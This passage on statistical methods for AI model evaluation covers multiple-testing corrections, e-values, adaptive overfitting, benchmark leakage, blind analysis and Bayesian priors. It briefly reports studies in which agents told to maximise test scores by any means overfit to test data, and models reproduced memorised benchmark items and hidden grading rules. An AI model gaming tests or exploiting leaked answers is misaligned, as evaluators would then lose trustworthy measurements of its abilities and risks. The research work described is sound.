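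When correcting for multiple tests, AI evaluators could count only the tests in one report, or everything the developer ran, including abandoned prompts and unreleased versions of the model. The widest count would include every test in the field. Evaluators who use a 5% significance level have little margin for error if they leave tests out, and outsiders usually can't tell how many tests a developer ran before choosing what to publish.

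Grosso and colleagues advise physicists to state which definition of "elsewhere" they used, what they scanned and why. An evaluator can do this by listing every model, hazard, prompt and scoring rule tried, and by printing the uncorrected p-value beside each result. Readers can then apply a wider correction. For a report covering 40 hazards, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00125, so a result with a p-value of 0.0004 passes. If the developer tested ten versions of the model for the same hazards and reported only the version with the most striking result, the correction has to cover 400 tests. The threshold is then 0.000125, and the same result fails.

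## What happens to the error rates when the same test is used repeatedly?

Corrections for multiple tests assume that the evaluator can count the tests and that earlier results did not determine which later tests to run. Both assumptions can fail when people reuse the same test. An evaluator may keep adding tasks and checking the result until it becomes significant. A developer may use test scores to choose between prompts or versions of a model. A model may also have memorized the questions and answers from its training data.

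A statistical correction can fully remove the effect of repeated checking. It can remove the effect of tuning only if it allows for everything the developer might have submitted, which is usually far more than the developer did submit. It cannot remove the effect of leaked questions, because a model that has memorized the answers does not pass by luck.

### Checking until something appears

Suppose two models are equally good and an evaluator compares them on 500 questions. A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the evaluator instead tests after every 100 questions and stops at the first significant difference, the false alarm rate is 14%. Ten equally spaced tests raise it to 19%, and 100 raise it to 37%. An evaluator who could keep testing forever would be certain to find a significant difference eventually.

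Colliders collect data for years, so physicists face the same problem. Grosso and colleagues call it the "look-elsewhen" effect, and trace physicists' interest in it to marginal signals that reached five sigma after surprisingly little extra data. Internal studies at CDF and CMS found the effect modest. When there is no signal, the highest significance seen while n events accumulate typically grows only as √(2 ln ln n), which is about 2.3 sigma for a million events and 2.6 for a trillion. By the same formula, it would reach five sigma only when n had more than 100,000 digits.

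Physicists also tend to analyse a few large batches of data instead of testing continuously. With five looks at a five-sigma threshold, the chance of a fluke is at most 5 × 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to 4.7 sigma. Five looks therefore weaken a physicist's evidence only slightly, but they nearly triple the error rate of an evaluator who tests at the 5% level.

Medical researchers who monitor trials while patients are still joining use *group-sequential* methods. They decide in advance how many times they will test the data, and set a stricter threshold for each test than they would for a single one. For five equally spaced tests, requiring a difference of 2.41 standard errors each time, instead of 1.96, keeps the total false alarm rate at 5%. Another common choice requires 4.56 standard errors at the first test, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04. This makes it hard to stop early but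 leaves the last test almost as sensitive as an ordinary one. Researchers who don't know when they will test the data can use an *alpha-spending function*, which sets how much of the 5% they may use up by each stage.

### E-values

An evaluator who uses an *e-value* doesn't need a schedule. The evaluator calculates this nonnegative number from the data, and it averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair when that hypothesis is true.

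Take a bettor who suspects that a coin favours heads. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on every toss, so that heads multiplies the money by 1.4 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1, so the bettor gains nothing on average. The multipliers are likelihood ratios, 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5, which compare a coin that lands heads 70% of the time with a fair one. After h heads and t tails, the e-value is

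E = 1.4ʰ × 0.6ᵗ

E is 12.1 after 15 heads in 20 tosses and 27.9 after 19 heads in 25. The bettor may check after every toss and reject the fair coin at the 5% level as soon as E reaches 20, because a fair coin has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever taking E that high. This result is called Ville's inequality. If the chance were greater, a bettor who planned to stop at 20 units would leave with more than the initial one unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

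Being free to stop at any time means needing stronger evidence to reject the fair coin. Someone who had planned exactly 20 tosses and got 15 heads would have a p-value of 0.021 and reject it, while the bettor, with 12.1 units, would have to keep going. The bet's success also depends on the coin's actual bias. If heads comes up 70% of the time, the bettor reaches 20 units after a little under 40 tosses on average, but if it comes up 60% of the time, the bettor's money tends to shrink slowly. One solution is to divide the first unit among several bets, such as 55%, 60% and 70% heads, and add up the winnings, since an average of e-values is also an e-value. Grosso and colleagues point out that choosing bets is harder in a search for anything unusual, because the physicist has no particular alternative to bet on.

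To compare two models, an evaluator can treat each question that only one of them passes as a coin toss. E-values also suit safety tests, such as the sequential test for a dangerous capability described earlier, which compares a rate of 1% with an acceptable rate of 0.1%. Each trial without the behaviour multiplies the e-value against the dangerous rate by 1.009, so it reaches 20 after 332 such trials. A test with a fixed number of trials needs 299, so the sequential test takes about a tenth more trials but lets the evaluator check the results as often as they like.

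Evaluators often need this freedom. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) presents a test for models that read financial charts. It reports that evaluators routinely stop runs early because the budget runs out, a company withdraws a model or interim results become available. It also warns that multiplying e-values question by question is invalid when questions are related, and recommends betting on whole groups of questions that are independent of each other.

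Even when the questions are unrelated, the test can wrongly favor one model if the models have different strengths. Suppose two models are equal over a whole benchmark, but one is better at algebra and the algebra questions come first. Someone who bet on that model question by question could reach 20 units before the other model caught up. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* by updating the e-values only after a complete run of the benchmark, with stakes in proportion to each part's share of the questions.

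In one study, ten models answered the school mathematics problems in GSM8K 20 times. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the ranking by average score, always because three closely matched models had changed places. The study's method certified a winner in 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs and left the other four undecided. The method's guarantees concern what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, not performance on new questions.

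### Tuning on the test

*Adaptive overfitting* happens when someone uses test scores to decide what to submit next, and the submissions come to fit the particular questions in the test. It can happen even if nobody sees the questions.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and a developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores close to 50%. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so all 100 sheets now do slightly better than chance. The developer then submits the sheets' majority answer to each question and scores about 60%. That is more than six standard errors above chance, but the developer would still score about 50% on new questions.

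A Bonferroni correction for 101 submissions would require a score of about 55%, so this result would pass easily. The correction fails because the earlier scores determined the final sheet. Each of the 100 scores was either above or below 50%, so the developer could have ended up with any of 2¹⁰⁰ final sheets. Correcting for all of them would raise the threshold to about 69%, and the fake result would fail.

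Computer scientists began to look for less drastic protection in the 2010s. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the *reusable holdout*, a program that controls the developer's access to the test. If a model does about equally well on the training data and the test, the program returns only the training score, from which the developer learns almost nothing new about the test. Otherwise it returns the test score with random noise added.

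Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the *Ladder* in the same year for public competitions. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. With a margin of three points, the developer with 100 random sheets would probably see the published score change only once or twice, and would learn almost nothing from it. Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the number of questions needed to answer k adaptive queries accurately grows as √k in general. With the Ladder, it grows only as the logarithm of k, as it would if the developer had chosen all k submissions in advance.

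Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter Ladder on AI agents that do machine-learning research. The agents learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. If an agent may submit 50 models and stops after its seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible histories. Even with a Bonferroni correction for that many, a test of 5,000 examples bounds the seventh record-holder's accuracy to within 4.7 points of its score. The bound for the first record-holder is 2.4 points. Across eight datasets, the agents did at least as well with this minimal feedback as with full scores.

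### How much damage tuning does in practice

Researchers had reused popular benchmarks for years without the Ladder, and many expected to find severe overfitting. In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked by building new test sets for two of these benchmarks, the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises their results as accuracy drops of 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet. Most of the drop came from small differences between the old and new images, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on the new test sets. A later study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions also found little overfitting.

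Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best result so far, and so behave roughly as if they were using the Ladder. Another explanation, from Bertran and colleagues, is that successful methods are usually simple. They compressed their agents' methods into instructions of at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room for quirks of a particular test. New agents that received these instructions, but had never seen the test scores, largely matched the original results.

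For contrast, the researchers gave agents access to the test data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the test data was more than 10% better than on fresh data. Agents working from short instructions could not reproduce these false gains.

Fregonara and colleagues measured how much scores are inflated when developers openly tune on the test. They trained 36,000 small models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of training settings and compared the version that did best on the test with the version that did best on separate data. The average inflation ranged from about 0.1 to 2.8 points. In 35 of 40 cases, it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

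When every model in the experiment was tuned on the test, the same model won on all five benchmarks, and the only changes in rank were swaps between two pairs of nearly equal models. But when only one model was tuned on the test, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. Tuning on the test therefore does the most harm when some developers do it and others don't. The experiment used random settings, and developers who let each result guide the next attempt could inflate their scores more.

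Allouah and Duchi doubt that the good record of older benchmarks will last, because leaderboards now report many separate scores. A model that sets no overall record may still be the best at coding or the best for its price, so even a Ladder would have to release much more information. They simulated deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, with up to 32,768 submissions each. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard also revealed the separate scores of any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

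### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking members of the public to choose between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

The researchers tried the same thing on a small scale. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies was within the published margin of error of about 20 points, so a company that can choose which score to publish can gain several places by luck alone. If that margin is a 95% interval and 27 versions were equally good,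 the highest-scoring one would on average score about 22 points too high.

This is the winner's curse, and readers could correct for it if they knew all 27 scores. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Companies that enter more models also collect more of the public's questions, which they can train on. In an experiment by the same researchers, raising the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Correcting for the number of versions would not remove this advantage.

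### Leaked questions

Developers train language models on text from much of the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four *base models*, models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers.

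Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, including a spelling mistake in one of them. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE had the highest average of the four models, 85.2. Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered its average to 68.6, the lowest of the four. That penalty is too harsh in one respect, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions anyway. But only complete matches were counted as leaks, so the count may have missed questions that the model had memorized less exactly.

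They also found signs of leaks in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a finished model that works as an agent. One task was to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checked, although the task never mentioned them. Its answers included hidden rules of this kind on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for its predecessor. On another benchmark, small changes to 89 coding tasks lowered its score from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may have been somewhat harder, so the fall of 15.8 points could overstate the effect of familiarity.

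More questions from the same source would only make such a result look more significant. An evaluator who knows the share of leaked questions, c, can treat leakage as a systematic uncertainty instead. If the model passes every leaked question and a share a of the others, its score is

S = c + (1 − c)a

A score of 80% with 30% of the questions leaked implies a true ability of 71%. For most commercial models, only the developer can estimate the fraction that leaked.

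New or private questions avoid the problem, but they are expensive and usually few. With 500 old and 500 new questions and scores near 80%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the comparison would reveal only a large leak. A new test may also differ in difficulty, as the new ImageNet images did, so a lower score on it doesn't prove that the old questions leaked. For example, METR measured a lower time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 when it left out the public tasks, but found no sign that memorisation explained the difference. Outsiders cannot check the quality of private questions. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer may receive the questions the first time anyone uses them.

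### Blind analysis

Many physicists now use *blind analysis* to keep their choices from strengthening a bump, as could happen in Rosenfeld's day. At first, they don't look at the *signal region*, the part of the data where a new particle would appear. They use simulations and the rest of the data to choose their *cuts* (the rules for keeping or discarding events), estimate the background and settle the statistical method. They also add artificial signals to simulated data to check that the method recovers them. They look at the signal region only when the procedure is final, and they report what they find.

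AI evaluators have two possible equivalents of a physics team's blind procedure. In *pre-registration*, they publish their hypothesis, method and criterion for success before the test. In MLOps Community's essay *Where's Your Pre-registration* (2025), a former physicist asks AI companies to do this before they announce a breakthrough. Readers can then see if the evaluators later changed the prompts or the scoring, although nothing is hidden from the evaluators themselves. A *sealed test set* hides the questions from the developer and the model, which prevents memorisation, but an evaluator who holds the questions could still try ten graders and report the most striking result. An AI evaluation may need both methods because it has to guard against the developer's choices as well as the evaluator's, whereas a physics team's blind procedure guards against the team's own.

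*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies blind analysis to AI agents that analyse particle physics data. An agent gets one public dataset, made from simulations of the CMS detector, and up to seven and a half hours to write an analysis program. The researchers then freeze the program and run it on between 10 and 40 sealed datasets, depending on the task. Each sealed dataset has its own hidden true values, and its simulated detector may behave differently. An agent that relies on remembering that the Higgs boson has a mass of 125 GeV will be wrong on a dataset where the mass is 115 GeV, and an agent that tuned its program to the public dataset will be wrong on most of the sealed ones.

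The agent must also state its uncertainty, σ. For each dataset, the penalty relative to an expert's analysis is

ln(σ/σ_expert) + ½(z² − 1)

where z is the agent's error divided by σ. Suppose an agent's typical error equals the expert's uncertainty, but it claims half that uncertainty. The first term rewards it with −0.69. But z is now 2, so the second term adds 1.5 and the agent ends up worse off than if it had been honest. Many agents made this mistake, stating uncertainties about as small as the expert's when their errors were larger.

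The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 60% of the experts' score, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 31%. Results varied widely between sessions. On a task that included measuring the Higgs mass, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49% but reached 89% in its best session, so publishing only that session would have been very misleading.

Novák and colleagues keep the sealed datasets secret but will score other people's programs on request. Developers who asked for many scores could gradually overfit to those datasets. Because a simulator produces the datasets, the researchers can respond by generating new ones with new hidden values. Designing each task still takes expert physicists. Few AI evaluations have a simulator that can generate new tasks whose answers are certain.

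### Separate sets for exploring and confirming

Many evaluators would object that they cannot work this way. A physics collaboration may spend years on one analysis, while the AI Security Institute had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators also have to experiment to find out what a new model can do. If they fixed every prompt and tool beforehand, they would probably underestimate the model, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating it.

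Evaluators can meet most of this objection by splitting the tasks into an exploratory set and a confirmatory set. They can try any prompt, tool or grader on the exploratory set, then freeze the setup, run it once on the confirmatory set and publish that score. With 300 independent tasks and a score near 80%, reserving 100 for exploration raises the standard error only from 2.3 points to 2.8. If the tasks come in families, each family should go entirely into one set, or evaluators will have practised on near-copies of the confirmatory tasks.

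*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this approach on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. A program used one set of questions to shortlist good prompts. The researchers then repeatedly split a second set, using one half to weight the shortlisted prompts and the other half to score them. The usual practice, reporting the best prompt's score on the whole second set, gave figures 1.0 to 3.1 points higher on average, partly because the two methods measure slightly different things. For one search method on the mathematics questions, the usual practice correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for the split method.

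Success rates, comparisons and negative claims need a confirmatory set, but a claim based on a single repeatable success, such as breaking into a secured network, does not.

A confirmatory set becomes less reliable if evaluators use it for every new release, because developers can adapt later models to earlier results. Suppose a developer submits ten models in turn and learns only whether each one passed. The first model cannot depend on any result, the second can depend on one, and the tenth on nine, so the developer could have submitted at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different models. A Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the threshold for a one-sided 5% test from 1.645 to 3.9 standard errors. To keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect, the evaluator would need about 3.6 times as many tasks as for a single release. Writing a new set for each release would take ten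 times as many. If the developer saw exact scores instead, there would be far more possible models, and reusing the set would soon stop saving tasks.

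## Do Bayesian methods work better with limited evaluation data?

Fresh tasks are scarce, so an evaluator who reserves unused tasks for a confirmatory test may have only a few dozen results to report. A Bayesian analysis can use a prior to add information from outside the test, such as how earlier models behaved or how the same model did on related tasks. This improves the estimate if the information is relevant. But when a dangerous behaviour never appears in the test, the estimate of its rate can depend mostly on the prior.

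### Limits and discoveries

Particle physicists use Bayesian methods. For example, the two Tevatron teams calculated Bayesian limits on the Higgs boson. Cousins says that physicists often use a prior to average over nuisance parameters, even when they treat the main quantity in a frequentist way. They usually base that prior on calibration data, which makes it easier to defend.

When physicists measure a quantity or set a limit on it, the prior usually matters less as data accumulate, and some priors also give intervals with good coverage. With one unknown quantity, the coverage error of intervals based on Jeffreys' prior shrinks as 1/n, where n is the sample size, compared with 1/√n for most other priors. But this result is for large samples, so it gives little assurance about coverage when an experiment has counted no events.

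To claim a discovery, a physicist must choose between "no signal" and "some signal". The prior's influence on that choice does not shrink as the physicist collects more data.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model is guessing on a test where each question has two possible answers. The evaluator assigns a 50% prior probability to guessing, which means a true success rate of exactly 50%. The evaluator spreads the other 50% over a bell-shaped distribution of success rates, centred on 50% with a standard deviation τ of 10 percentage points.

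The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data if the null hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if it is false. Here "false" covers many possible success rates, so the evaluator averages over them using the prior. If the standard error of the score, σ, is much smaller than τ, the result is approximately

Bayes factor = (τ/σ) × e^(−z²/2)

where z is the number of standard errors between the score and 50%. A value above 1 favours guessing. In every row of the table, the score is three standard errors above 50%, so the two-sided p-value is always 0.0027.

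| Questions | Score | Bayes factor | Probability that the model is guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 51.5% | 0.22 | 18% |
| 1 million | 50.15% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 100 million | 50.015% | 22 | 96% |

A frequentist would reject guessing in all three cases. A Bayesian would reject it only weakly in the first and would be nearly sure in the last that the model was guessing, because the alternative hypothesis spreads its probability over success rates from about 30% to 70%. The standard error is so small that a score of 50.015% is inconsistent with nearly all of those rates, but the score is only three standard errors from the rate that guessing predicts.

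Harold Jeffreys described this difference in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley called it a paradox in 1957. M. S. Bartlett soon pointed out that Lindley had left out the width of the prior, and that including it makes the answer much more arbitrary. If the prior width τ were 1 point instead of 10, the Bayes factor for a million questions would fall from 2.2 to 0.22, and the same data would favour real ability.

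No evaluator has 100 million questions, but a milder version of the paradox can occur in ordinary benchmarks. A score of 51% on 10,000 questions is two standard errors above guessing, with a p-value of 0.046. Yet with τ at 10 points, the Bayes factor is 2.7 in favour of guessing.

Cousins argues that the conditions for the paradox are common in particle physics. One of his examples is a 1980s experiment that looked for a forbidden decay of a particle called the neutral kaon. Earlier experiments had ruled out rates above about 10⁻⁸, and the new one aimed for a precision of 10⁻¹². Cousins thought there was about a 1% chance that a new force would cause the decay, and his prior for the decay rate had a width of around 10⁻⁸.

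With those figures, τ/σ is 10,000, and a five-sigma excess would give a Bayes factor of about 0.037, or 27 to 1 in favour of a new force. Because the prior odds were 99 to 1 against a new force, the probability that there was none would still be 79%. A flat prior over the same range would make it about 60%. Someone who expected a rate nearer 10⁻¹⁰ would be 96% sure that there was a new force, and the experiment could not show which prior width was right.

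Statisticians have looked for a standard prior width that does not depend on personal belief. One proposal sets τ equal to the uncertainty of a single observation. Cousins objects that a physics result combines many kinds of event and calibration, so it is unclear what counts as a single observation. The proposal suits AI benchmarks better, since evaluators can count questions. But if 300 related tasks carry only as much information as 81 independent ones, the Bayes factor changes by a factor of 1.9 depending on which number the evaluator uses.

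The paradox also requires a serious belief that the null hypothesis is exactly true. Physicists often have one, because a law of nature may set a quantity to exactly zero. Two different AI models almost never have exactly the same success rate, so an evaluator comparing them doesn't need to assign prior probability to an exact tie. A posterior for the difference between them is more useful, and it depends less on the prior as data accumulate.

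### Zero events and three priors

A harmful behaviour that never appears in testing is a harder case. Suppose a model completes 300 independent trials without showing it. The beta distributions, written Beta(a, b), are a convenient family of priors for the behaviour's rate. After k occurrences in n trials, the prior becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so each occurrence adds one to a and each clean trial adds one to b.

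The *uniform prior*, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. *Jeffreys' prior* for this problem is Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0% and 100%. Beta(1, 999) expresses a belief that the behaviour is rare, with an average rate of 0.1%. The table gives the 95% upper limit, meaning the rate has a 95% probability of being below it.

| Prior | Before the test | After 300 clean trials | After 3,000 clean trials |
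|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| Jeffreys | 99.4% | 0.64% | 0.06% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.30% | 0.23% | 0.07% |

The uniform prior gives practically the same bound as the exact frequentist limit, but it isn't neutral. It implies a 99% probability, before any testing, that the model misbehaves more than 1% of the time, which few evaluators believe about a model they are about to test.

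A Beta(1, 999) prior gives a bound less than a quarter as high as the uniform prior does, but that low bound comes almost entirely from the prior. The bound was 0.30% before the test, and 300 clean trials lowered it only to 0.23%. An evaluator who started from the uniform prior would need another 998 clean trials after the first 300 to get the same bound.

Collecting ten times as much data brings the first and third priors closer together, but the bounds from the uniform and Jeffreys priors keep the same ratio for as long as the behaviour never appears. These two priors differ in how they treat rates very near zero, and trials without the behaviour cannot distinguish between such rates.

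These bounds also differ in coverage. If the true rate is 0.5%, the bound from Beta(1, 999) includes it in only 19% of tests with 300 trials. With Jeffreys' prior, the lowest coverage for low true rates is 85%, which occurs just above 0.64%. A Bayesian can reply that a rate as high as 0.5% was improbable under the Beta(1, 999) prior, but that reassures only people who accept the prior.

The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox returns if the evaluator thinks the behaviour may never occur. Suppose three evaluators each give a 50% probability to a rate of exactly zero. The first spreads the other 50% evenly over rates up to 100%, the second over rates up to 1%, and the third over rates up to 0.1%. After the same 300 trials without the behaviour, their probabilities that the rate is zero are 99.7%, 76% and 54%, respectively. The evaluator who allowed for the highest rates is now the most confident that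 the model never shows the behaviour.

### Where a prior could come from

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests basing priors on models from the same developer or family, or on earlier evaluations in similar areas. It also proposes that evaluators store what they learn from each model and use it as the prior for later tests. It recommends mild priors that data can easily overturn, and simulating results from each prior before using it to check that they look plausible.

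Beta(1, 999) could come from such a record, since it is the posterior from a uniform prior and 998 clean trials of the previous model. Using it as the prior for the new model assumes that the two models have the same rate. That might be reasonable for a small update, but a new training method, much more computing power or access to new tools would each be a reason to doubt it.

Evaluators can sometimes tell from the data that a prior is wrong. Under Beta(1, 999), the chance of seeing the behaviour three or more times in 300 trials is 1.2%, so an evaluator who saw it three times should suspect that the new model is unlike the old one. An evaluator who never saw it would have no such reason for suspicion, which is dangerous because a new model with a true rate of 0.5% would still have a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without showing the behaviour.

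An evaluator can allow for a break in advance by mixing two priors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the old record applies and a 50% chance that it doesn't, in which case the rate follows Beta(1, 99), with an average of 1%. After 300 clean trials, the 95% bound is 0.41%, compared with 0.23% if the evaluator relies on the old record alone. The result now depends on the assumed chance of a break, which is a judgement, but one that readers can see and dispute.

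Capabilities can change more abruptly than this. GPT-6 Astra, for example, succeeded in all 11 of its completed attacks on a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into. Suppose, for illustration, that the older model had failed ten times and the evaluator had counted each failure as a full trial in the prior for the new one. The new model's 11 successes would then have given an estimated success rate of only 52%, compared with 86% if each old failure had counted as a tenth of a trial.

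A trend across several models might make a better prior than the last model alone, but using a trend requires choosing a growth curve. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian analysis of METR's task results, fitted four growth curves that matched past models about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the 95% interval for when AI systems could complete tasks that take a person 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033. With accelerating growth, it ran from July 2028 to March 2032. The analyst also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, and the posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior.

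### Sharing information between tasks

Evaluators can also use results from other parts of the same test. A *hierarchical model* assumes that related groups of tasks have separate but similar success rates, and estimates from the data how similar they are.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks in each of several cyberattack skills. Its average score is 50%, but in one skill it passes eight of the ten tasks. A simplified calculation works as follows:

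1. Find how much scores on ten tasks would vary by chance. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 15.8 points.
2. Measure how much the scores actually vary between skills. If their standard deviation is 18.7 points, the real differences account for √(18.7² − 15.8²), or about 10 points.
3. Calculate how much weight the skill's own score deserves. This is the variance of the real differences divided by the total variance, 10²/(10² + 15.8²), or 0.29.
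4. Move the score towards the average. The estimate is 50 + 0.29 × 30, or about 59%.

Statisticians call this movement *shrinkage*. The standard error of the estimate falls from 15.8 points to 8.5 because the estimate also uses results from the other skills. If the model had passed 80 of 100 tasks in that skill, the skill's own score would have had a weight of 0.8 and the estimate would have been 74%. A full Bayesian analysis also puts priors on the overall average and the spread between skills, and averages over the plausible values of both.

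Shrinkage reduces the average error if the skills really are similar, but it can mislead a safety evaluator about the skill that matters most. A model that is unusually good at one kind of attack would look less capable after shrinkage. If the evaluator would raise an alarm at 70%, shrinking the estimate from 80% to 59% would prevent the alarm. An outlier like this is a reason to run more tasks in that skill.

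HiBayES is a software package for fitting such models. Luettgau and colleagues designed it for tests with a nested structure and few results, including tests with fewer than 20 data points, because running an AI agent on a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. Arawjo's package is frequentist, though some of its intervals come from Bayesian methods, and it gives no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks.

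The question-and-answer tests that Luettgau and colleagues use as examples are fairly large. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to the simple averages. The overall estimates differed more. The simple average over all the questions is 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions, while HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two areas. That difference comes mainly from weighting the areas equally, which a frequentist could do too.

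HiBayES compared the same model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, and its Bayesian analysis found differences similar to those from ordinary significance tests. For example, both methods favoured GPT-4o on a set of data-science problems, where the 95% intervals were 47% to 53% for GPT-4o and 34% to 40% for the other model. With hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark, the choice of method made little difference.

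Their third example was closer to the tests that evaluators find hardest. Four AI models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with about ten runs of each task at each setting. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0% or 100%. A version of the statistical model that let each task have its own success rate predicted the results much better than one that did not. It showed that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

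The priors can matter a great deal when a test is small. In the two question-and-answer examples, the prior for the spread between areas put 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points near a success rate of 50%. Those examples had thousands of questions, which easily overrode the prior. With only ten tasks per skill and a spread of 0.1, the score of 80% in the earlier example would shrink to 51%, and the evaluator would have learned almost nothing about that skill from the test.

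One rule that Luettgau and colleagues propose is also unsafe. Under it, two models are equivalent if the narrower of their credible intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose a model passes seven of ten tasks, which with a uniform prior gives a 95% interval of 39% to 89%. It would then be equivalent both to a model that passed 500 of 1,000 tasks and to one that passed 800. To show that two models are nearly equal, an evaluator should choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and calculate the probability that the difference is smaller than that.

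Luettgau and colleagues also argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Shrinkage does counteract the winner's curse, since it pulls the luckiest scores down the most. But unlike the Bonferroni correction, it does not guarantee a false alarm rate, and how well it protects against flukes depends on how well the model describes the real differences.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper for ICML 2026, provides more direct evidence by comparing hierarchical Bayesian models with ordinary confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On the agent benchmark, the estimated effect of reasoning effort changed with the amount of data about a quarter as much under the hierarchical models as under a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This stability is an advantage when data are limited, but it doesn't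 show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior can also keep a wrong estimate steady.

### Finding the groups automatically

A hierarchical model requires tasks to be sorted into groups. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer the groups from the prompts' wording, using a method they first posted in October 2025. A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then sorts the prompts into clusters, and the Bayesian model assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate. The Bayesian model treats the number of clusters as unknown and averages over the possibilities. The overall score gives every cluster equal weight, so a cluster of 50 near-copies of one attack counts no more than a cluster containing a single unusual attack.

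The method was tested on four sets of prompts from Garak, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses. Two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, answered each prompt 25 times. Treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On prompts left out of the fit, the clustered model's prediction errors were 4% to 73% smaller than those of simpler methods.

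Clustering could also change the comparison between the two models. On one set of attacks, ordinary averages gave rates of 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. Automatic clustering removed much of this apparent gap, giving rates of 26% and 24%, but Mamba's rate was still higher. When the researchers grouped the prompts by hand, the order reversed, with rates of 20% for Mamba and 23% for Pythia.

The method's intervals also need careful interpretation. For Mamba on those attacks, the 95% interval was 24% to 28%, which is much narrower than the ordinary interval of 22% to 40% and excludes the 20% from the hand-made groups. Allowing for related prompts usually widens an interval, but this one is narrow because the method treats the clusters as fixed and has 25 answers to every prompt. The interval mostly describes accuracy on the benchmark, not on new kinds of attack.

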